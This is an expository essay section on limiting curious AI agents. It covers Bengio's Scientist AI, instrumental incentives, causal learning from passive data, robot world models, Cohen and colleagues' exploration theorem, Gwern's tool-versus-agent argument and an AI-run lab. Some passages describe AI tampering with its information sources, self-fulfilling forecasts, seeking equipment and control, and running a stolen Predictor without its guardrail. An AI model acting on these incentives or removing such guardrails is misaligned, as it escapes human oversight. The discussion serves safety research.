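The Predictor can't learn from a fixed dataset what lies under a particular building if nobody has ever drilled there. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues therefore describes a research cycle in which the Scientist AI maintains probabilities for competing theories, proposes experiments to help distinguish them, and learns from the results. A guardrail screens out dangerous and unethical proposals, and humans then carry out or simulate the remaining experiments.

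The proposals come from a separate experiment generator, which suggests an experiment more often the more information gain it promises. Training the generator requires no real experiments:

1. The current generator suggests an experiment.
2. The Scientist AI samples one of the theories it considers plausible.
3. Assuming that this theory is true, it samples an outcome.

Another network learns from many such cases to estimate the information gain of any experiment. Each case supplies the logarithm of a ratio, the outcome's probability under the sampled theory divided by its overall probability. For the box with a button, the theory might be that the button works, and the outcome might be that the door opens. That outcome has probability 1 under the theory and 1/2 overall, so the ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit.

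So the curiosity reward returns in the generator, in a fairly mild form. The generator is rewarded for information about theories, which are closer to fixed laws than to a changing state, so shuffling a pack of cards would earn nothing. The score also comes from simulated outcomes, so influencing what happens in a real laboratory would not raise it.

The generator's suggestions are still biased towards control. On the building site, surface samples are expected to yield 3 bits, and a full survey with the drill is expected to yield 8. If these were the only two experiments and the generator suggested each in proportion to its expected gain, it would suggest the drill 73% of the time. People would then decide whether to allow drilling, much as the mentor does in Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, so the bias can affect the site only through their decision.

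Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that designs experiments might tamper with its sources of information. They propose ruling out experiments that involve such tampering and treating the AI's own computations as outside the imagined world in which the experiment takes place. The AI would then have no use for a plan to alter its own code. This resembles declaring part of the world "delicate" and has the same weakness, since somebody has to list what counts as tampering.

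The 2026 paper sets stricter limits on the Predictor and discusses experiments less. People, or ordinary code with explicit rules, would do any searching, simulating or data-gathering. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, developers should judge it by how much it improves the Predictor's accuracy on the fixed objective, never by its effects in the world. The paper does not cover a Scientist AI with the full abilities of an agent.

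### Does the loop between runs restore an incentive?

The safety argument covers only a single training run. Bengio and colleagues point out that the current Predictor gains nothing by manipulating future data, because its dataset is already fixed. But they also allow developers to record what happened after release and add it to a larger dataset for a later run, so the first Predictor's answers can influence the data used to train the second.

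If developers retrain the system every year on everything recorded so far and never compare versions, the first Predictor may change the second one's training data, but no step in the process selects for predictors that do so. Kosoy's forecaster, which drifted towards always predicting B, likewise had influence without an incentive to use it.

Treating answers as interventions should help with the drift. In Kosoy's example, a Predictor that keeps track of which forecast came first can learn that "A with probability 99%" and "B for certain" would each come true if published. The scaffold has to pick one using a rule people can inspect, such as choosing the forecast with the lower risk of harm. People then make the choice, whereas in Kosoy's example it depended on an accident of the forecaster's history.

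An incentive can return if somebody selects among versions of a Predictor. For example, a company might run ten Predictors with slightly different settings for a year, then build next year's versions from the one whose forecasts came true most often. A Predictor that made self-fulfilling forecasts would have an advantage, so its settings would spread. Krueger and colleagues found the same mechanism in population-based training, where selection happens after each training interval instead of each year.

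The 2026 paper forbids this under its rule that outcomes after release must not influence which future Predictors are selected. The rule will be hard to follow. A company breaks it by dropping a version because customers found it unreliable, which most people would want the company to do. A partial solution is to compare versions only on records from before any of them went into use. That removes the advantage of self-fulfilling forecasts, but makes it harder to notice that a version has gone wrong in some new way.

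If the experiment generator scores each experiment for what that experiment alone would teach, buying a drill scores nothing, because the purchase reveals nothing about the rock to be drilled. But researchers would be tempted to score whole programmes of experiments, since telescopes and particle accelerators become worthwhile only over many years. The generator would then have an instrumental incentive to suggest acquiring equipment and access, and doing whatever kept the programme going.

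So the loop doesn't restore the incentive by itself. The incentive returns when people select Predictors by their results in the world or extend the generator's horizon over several runs, and there are good scientific reasons to do both. A research group also wants more data, and it plans over many runs whatever the software does. Under the split, people are the ones who seek instruments and access, and others can refuse them or hold them responsible. That protection weakens if the group lets an AI agent run the experiments.

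### From a model to an agent

Acting is also hard to separate from knowledge, because an agent needs a world model to act well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals has, in effect, learned a world model. The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose a button opens a door with a probability p that we don't know. We let an agent choose between two goals for the next 20 presses: open the door at most k times, or more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of them. If p is 0.35, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7. From this switch, we can estimate p as 7/20 without looking inside the agent.

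Let n be the number of steps in the longest goals that the agent can handle, and δ its rate of failure compared with the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent and a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent that fails half the time can still reveal an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and recovered the model with a low average error even though their agents failed completely at some goals.

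A designer therefore can't keep a capable, general worker from having a world model, because training it on enough tasks will build one. The result doesn't hold for myopic agents. An agent that is perfect at reaching goals in a single step may reveal nothing about the probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model, though it may have one.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that chooses at random must now fail less than half the time, because tossing a coin between the two goals would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, a much smaller set of goals is enough, each with just two alternatives.

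The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The test goals refer to the true state of the world, even if the agent can't observe it, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. After its first move, the agent can do perfectly well by wandering at random, as long as it knows which of the two goals is more likely to come about that way. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

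These theorems don't imply that a world model must contain an agent, so they don't rule out a Predictor that only predicts. But Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, with no further contact with the environment. A short program that used the Predictor to choose actions would be an agent, and it could be given any goal. It could list 1,000 possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the goal, carry out the best one, add the result to the next question and repeat.

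The Predictor has to be good at this sort of question because the guardrail depends on estimating how an answer would change the probability of harm. Someone else could use the calculation that lets the scaffold reject the most harmful answer to choose that answer instead. Bengio and colleagues described this misuse in 2025 and proposed to prevent it with technical guardrails, secure access and regulation. None of these would stop someone who had stolen a copy of the Predictor and ran it without the scaffold.

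## How much does an agent lose by not intervening?

Each design so far limits what a curious agent may do to learn, so each may leave it knowing less. How much less depends on how the agent would otherwise have learned. It can receive data without acting, choose what to observe (for example, by aiming a camera or picking a file to open), or intervene, which is the only one of the three that requires the power to change anything.

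### Choosing what to look at

Suppose a machine stopped at some moment during a 1,000-minute recording and stayed off. The agent wants to know when it stopped, to within a minute. It can check any moment of the recording to see whether the machine was still running.

If the agent looks at random moments, it needs about 1,000 looks. After n looks, the gap between the last time it saw the machine running and the first time it saw the machine stopped averages about 2,000/n minutes. After 1,000 looks, the gap averages two minutes, and guessing that the machine stopped in the middle of it is off by half a minute on average. Most of those looks teach the agent nothing, because once the gap is 10 minutes wide, 99 out of 100 random moments fall outside it.

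An agent that can choose when to look would start at minute 500. If the machine is still running then, it looks next at minute 750, and otherwise at minute 250. Each look halves the interval in which the machine could have stopped, so ten looks reduce it to 1,000/2¹⁰ = 0.98 minutes. Finding the stopping time to within a thousandth of a minute takes roughly a million random looks, compared with 20 chosen ones.

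The agent learned about a hundred times faster without touching the machine. It only needed to choose which stored data to read, which was the most restricted action set. A reward for information gain would lead it to the same choices, because looking at the middle of the gap yields a full bit of information and looking anywhere else yields less. An agent with hardly any control can therefore get much of the benefit of curiosity.

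The benefit isn't always this large. Halving works because each look rules out everything on one side of the point checked. If the agent had to find a single faulty lamp among 1,000, it would need about 500 looks on average, whatever order it chose. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites intermediate gains, of 50% or more, for statistical studies that shift their effort towards whatever is hardest to estimate.

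### What watching cannot settle

Suppose a valve and a lamp are each on half the time, and an agent watching them records these frequencies:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Valve open | 45% | 5% |
| Valve shut | 5% | 45% |

The agent will see exactly these figures if the valve controls the lamp and the lamp matches it nine times out of ten, or if the lamp controls the valve with the same reliability. It can't tell which is true by watching for longer or by choosing carefully when to watch.

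The agent can test whether the valve or the lamp is the cause by opening the valve by hand. The lamp will then be on 90% of the time if the valve is the cause, but only half the time if the lamp is. If the agent tries this ten times and finds the lamp on nine times, the odds in favour of the valve are (0.9/0.5)⁹ × (0.1/0.5), or about 40 to 1. As *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes, much research on causal learning studies how to infer causes from passive data, which is far harder than learning by intervening.

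With three or more variables, an agent can sometimes learn the direction of causation just by watching. Suppose smoke and floods are unrelated, and either one, but nothing else, sets off an alarm. Across all days, smoke gives no information about floods. But if the alarm rang on a day without smoke, there must have been a flood. If there are no hidden causes, this pattern can arise only if smoke and floods both affect the alarm.

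Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find every causal link among N variables. In each experiment, the agent sets some of the variables at random, which cuts them off from their usual causes, and watches the others. The number it needs in the worst case depends on how many variables it can set at once:

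- one variable: N − 1 experiments
- at most k variables, where k is less than N/2: (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k
- any number of variables: log₂ N + 1, rounded down

| Variables in the system | One at a time | Up to 16 at once | Any number at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 11 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 191 | 11 |

The saving again comes from halving. The agent gives each variable a different binary number. In the first experiment it randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, in the second those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment changes one and leaves the other alone. If the untouched variable responds, the agent has found a cause. If it doesn't, the link may run the other way or not exist, and the agent can settle which with the one extra "experiment", in which it watches the system without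 intervening.

An agent can disturb its world more by running fewer experiments. With 1,024 variables, the fast method sets 512 of them in each of ten experiments, for a total of 5,120 settings, while the slow method makes 1,023. Because the fast method requires control of half the variables at once, an agent in a hurry to learn about causes would have an instrumental incentive to seek wide control, even though a patient one could learn the same things by changing one variable at a time.

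These bounds assume no hidden factor acting on two of the variables, no feedback loops, and an unbiased sample. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that each experiment yields enough data to know exactly which variables are independent. Hidden causes matter a lot in practice. If an unseen timer drove both the valve and the lamp, opening the valve by hand would not affect the lamp, just as if the lamp were the cause. But the worst case is a system in which every variable is linked to every other, and systems with fewer links often need fewer experiments.

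An agent can sometimes learn what causes what without intervening. If lightning occasionally jolts the valve open, at moments unrelated to anything else in the factory, the agent can learn whether the valve affects the lamp by watching what the lamp does next. Such natural experiments depend on assumptions the agent may be unable to check, in this case that lightning doesn't also reach the lamp through the wiring. Background knowledge can also substitute for intervening. If the lamp always changes a second before the valve and nothing else acts on both, the valve can't be the cause. In some cases the shape of the data is enough to show which variable is the cause, for instance when two variables have a straight-line relation and the random disturbances don't follow a bell curve.

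### Learning from other people's experiments

An agent that doesn't intervene may still be able to learn from other people's interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental data are still experimental when the reader had no part in producing them. The internet has many records of interventions and their results, from scientific articles to accounts of fixing a program. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) likewise argues that language models absorb causal knowledge from scientific text without doing experiments.

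Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system could passively learn how to experiment, as well as what experiments reveal. They trained an agent to imitate records of an expert working with systems of five linked variables. In each record, the expert changed every variable once to see what it affected, then used what it had learned to push one variable as high as possible. The agent took no actions of its own during training.

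Variable D never affected variable E in the training systems, even indirectly. In the test systems, E depended most strongly on D or on something that acted through D. The agent, which could now act, ran the experiments, found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations that had never appeared in training.

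The researchers also gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, four worked examples of a puzzle in which the player experiments to find out which feature of an object matters. The model could then solve puzzles where the feature that mattered had never mattered in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

This result favors passive training, within limits. The agent learned from a near-perfect expert, on small systems without feedback. It also had to intervene during the test, because watching the new system wasn't enough. Lampinen and colleagues stress that active learning is often much more efficient. People also seem to need active learning, at least for some problems. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), adults who ran their own tests did well at finding causes that work only in combination. Those who proposed tests but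 saw the results of someone else's tests did as badly as people who had only watched, perhaps because those tests were chosen to answer someone else's questions.

A system can learn how to experiment without being rewarded for experimenting, which matters for a design like the Scientist AI, where people carry out the experiments. But this also means that a system trained only on records may still be able to experiment if somebody later connects it to a laboratory.

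### Robots that learned mostly from video

The largest test of how much an agent can learn by watching comes from robotics. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a world model in two stages.

1. A network learned from more than a million hours of internet video with parts of each clip hidden. It predicted the hidden parts as summaries of their content, which let it ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.
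2. The researchers froze that network and trained a second one to predict what a camera would show after a given movement of a robot arm. For this they used under 62 hours of recordings, in which people operated an arm by remote control.

To use the model, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The robot tries out many sequences of movements in the model, picks the one whose predicted result looks most like the picture, makes the first movement and plans again.

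Assran and colleagues tested this on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded movements. These are the average success rates, from ten trials per task in each laboratory:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
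| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The picking and placing was easier than it sounds, because the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate steps. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

The 62 hours of robot recordings made up less than one hour in 16,000 of the training material, but they were essential because the video stage alone gave the model no way to predict what a particular movement of the arm would do. The recordings were of interventions made by people. This suggests that a system that has watched a great deal may need few interventions, and perhaps none of its own, to learn simple physical skills.

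*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026), a successor to this work, relies much more on robot data. It starts from a newer version of the video network and adds 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, over 100 times as much as before. Its largest model needs only a single picture of the finished task. With a real arm, it grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. The earlier system picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts, but it was given intermediate pictures, and the robot has to plan much further ahead without them.

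In simulation, the abilities appeared in a regular order as training computation increased. Moving the arm to a position took about 10²⁰ operations, getting around an obstacle about 10²¹, and pushing an object towards a target about 10²². Learning what a push does to an object therefore took roughly 100 times as much training computation as learning where the arm will go. Zholus and colleagues also found that the prediction error approached a floor that larger models would not get below with the same data and training method. Training on longer predictions lowered the floor, so the data weren't the only limit. RoboJEPA learned from existing datasets, so it is still an open question whether a robot that chose its own experiments could lower the floor further.

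### The price of trying everything

An agent that holds back from some experiments may also never find the best course of action. A standard called asymptotic optimality rules this out. It requires that the agent's expected future reward eventually approach the best possible from its current position, in every environment that a computer program could describe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that meeting this standard is dangerous to the agent.

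Suppose an agent presses a red switch five times, gets nothing, and never presses it again. One possible environment is identical to the real one until the sixth press, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would see the same things there, so it would behave the same way and never collect that reward. It is therefore not optimal in every environment. To guarantee that it is, the agent has to keep pressing the switch forever, and keep trying every other plan that a program could carry out and that it keeps having the chance to try.

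Suppose each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. It has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. In the theorem's general form, every event either happens or becomes permanently unreachable, with probability 1. Applied to the agent's destruction, this means the agent is eventually either destroyed or left unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it had no way to destroy itself.

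The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent can't exclude any computable environment in advance.
- Nobody restarts the environment after a disaster.
- The real environment contains no "heaven", meaning a course of action that brings nearly maximal rewards for ever. An agent that had found one could safely stop exploring.

A slightly weaker version of the result holds for agents that only need to be optimal on average over time. It covers dangers that the agent meets regularly. The best-known agents with either optimality guarantee end up the same way even if a heaven exists. Two of them explore by seeking information gain, as the knowledge-seeking agents of Orseau and colleagues do.

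Despite the paper's title, the guarantee causes more of the harm than curiosity does. An agent that explores only while exploring seems worthwhile can stop. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can always earn half a point by taking one action. Another action gives nothing at first, then either gives a full point from some unknown step onwards or never does, and the agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. It is right to try this action at the start. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103, and another attempt would reduce the agent's expected reward per step from 0.5 to less than 0.46. So it stops trying, and it would never find out if the rewards began at step 1,000.

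Giving up the guarantee seems a small loss. It requires only that the agent do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, so an agent in an inescapable trap can still satisfy it. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. He was right not to test it. There is less reason to give up the guarantee in a simulator, where somebody can undo every mistake.

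Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative agent called Mentee. Like the agent in the sealed room, it lets a mentor explore on its behalf, but it plans further ahead. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of handing control to the mentor falls to zero. In a small simulated environment with permanent dangers, it did better than both the agents with the guarantee and its own rather weak mentor. However, it may never discover a good strategy that no mentor would try, and its safety depends on the mentor not making a fatal mistake.

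### Would agents that act outcompete tools that don't?

Even if developers can do without the guarantee, they may be unable to compete if they practise restraint and their rivals don't. Gwern makes this argument about "tool AIs", which only supply information for people to act on. He argues that systems that act for themselves will be both cheaper and more intelligent than these tools.

The economic argument is that waiting for human decisions causes delay. If a person's decisions take up half the time of a process, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. As the software improves, the person accounts for a growing share of the delay, and eventually of the errors. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs. The players chose most of the moves at first, later picked among the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 were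 increasingly losing games through their own mistakes. Customers also tend to want the result itself, just as someone who asks for directions usually wants to be at the destination.

Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system better at learning, because it can choose its data, decide how long to think about a problem and run its own experiments. He adds a proof that agents can't be worse than tools, since an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action. The proof has the same form as Tarsney's point that a surviving agent can imitate a dead one. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and plans far enough ahead to benefit from exploring.

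The proof doesn't show how large the advantage is. Most of Gwern's examples of useful action take place inside the computer, such as choosing which parts of an input to concentrate on, how fast to learn and which examples to train on. The agent that found when the machine stopped also got its hundredfold advantage from this kind of choice. So the argument about intelligence is a strong reason to let systems choose, but a much weaker reason to let them intervene.

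Another reply is that AI systems learn most of what they know from fixed data. The video network in V-JEPA 2 is one example, and Lampinen and colleagues made the same observation about language models in 2023. Developers have since put far more effort into training by trial and error, so this reply is now somewhat weaker.

The argument about delay is harder to answer, but its strength depends on the work. In high-speed trading, having a person approve each order is a severe disadvantage. If an experiment takes a week and approval takes an hour, removing the approver saves only 0.6% of the total time.

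### What AI-run laboratories have measured

Automated laboratories let a program choose and run experiments, so they should show how much choosing them helps. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes one that OpenAI built with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI contrasts biology, where progress requires experiments that take time and money, with mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate an idea without a physical experiment. By this account, an agent that doesn't intervene may lose almost nothing in pure mathematics but a great deal in a search for better laboratory recipes.

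The laboratory looked for a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed experiments, Ginkgo's machines ran them, and GPT-5 interpreted the results and planned the next round. The work took more than 36,000 experiments. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the cost per gram of protein fell 40% below the best previous result, and protein per litre rose 27%. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions that the AI wasn't responsible for all the improvement.

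The 40% figure compares the final recipe with earlier work, so it reflects the number of experiments and the scientists' contributions as well as the quality of GPT-5's choices. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reviews two measures that would separate these. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method, such as picking experiments at random, needs to reach a given target, divided by the number the system needs. For example, if random choice would have needed 360,000 experiments to find an equally cheap recipe, GPT-5's acceleration factor would be about 10. The enhancement factor compares the quality of the system's results with the reference method's after the same number of experiments.

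The acceleration factor measures the gain from choosing interventions well, but not the gain from being able to intervene at all. The baseline laboratory picks its experiments at random, but it still mixes chemicals. Researchers would need a third system that learned from existing records alone to measure the gain from intervening.

The number of experiments also affects Gwern's argument about delay. A scientist who spent one minute on each of 36,000 proposals would need 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Approving them in batches of 1,000 would take 36 decisions. The scientist would know less about each experiment, but that may be acceptable for mixtures of well-understood ingredients.

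### What each design gives up

Researchers have mostly measured what an agent loses under these designs in reward or task success, and seldom in knowledge. In the table, "not measured" means none of the studies named so far measured the loss.

| Design | Knowledge it gives up | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding information about fixed laws only | The present state of things that keep changing | No loss of exploration in Aslanides's mazes, where this agent visited the most tiles |
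| Leaving some of the agent's influence out of the reward | Whatever the agent could learn only through that influence | Not measured for curiosity. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender, no meaningful loss of accuracy and under 15% more training time |
| Short horizon with an overseer's approval | Discoveries that need long preparation, if the overseer doesn't foresee their value | Not measured for curiosity. In Camera Dropbox, 99.9% intended behaviour with perfect approval, but 11.9% in Heath's briefly trained version with learned approval |
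| Looking without intervening | Causal directions that watching can't settle | Not measured |
| Separate rewards for looking and moving | Views that depend on the two working together | Mixed. In Shang and Ryoo's tests, the door-opening score fell by more than a quarter, while the block-lifting score rose by at least a fifth |
| Experiments within a safe set | Anything that only an unsafe experiment would reveal | Somewhat lower final reward in As and colleagues' small control tasks |
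| Separate explorer and worker | Current facts about places the explorer never visits | Small. With Plan2Explore, nearly the same performance as an agent that had the task reward throughout |
| Predictor trained on a fixed dataset | Facts that nobody has recorded | Not measured |
| Exploration by a mentor | Strategies that no mentor would try | None in Cohen and colleagues' one small environment, where the agent beat both its mentor and its rivals |
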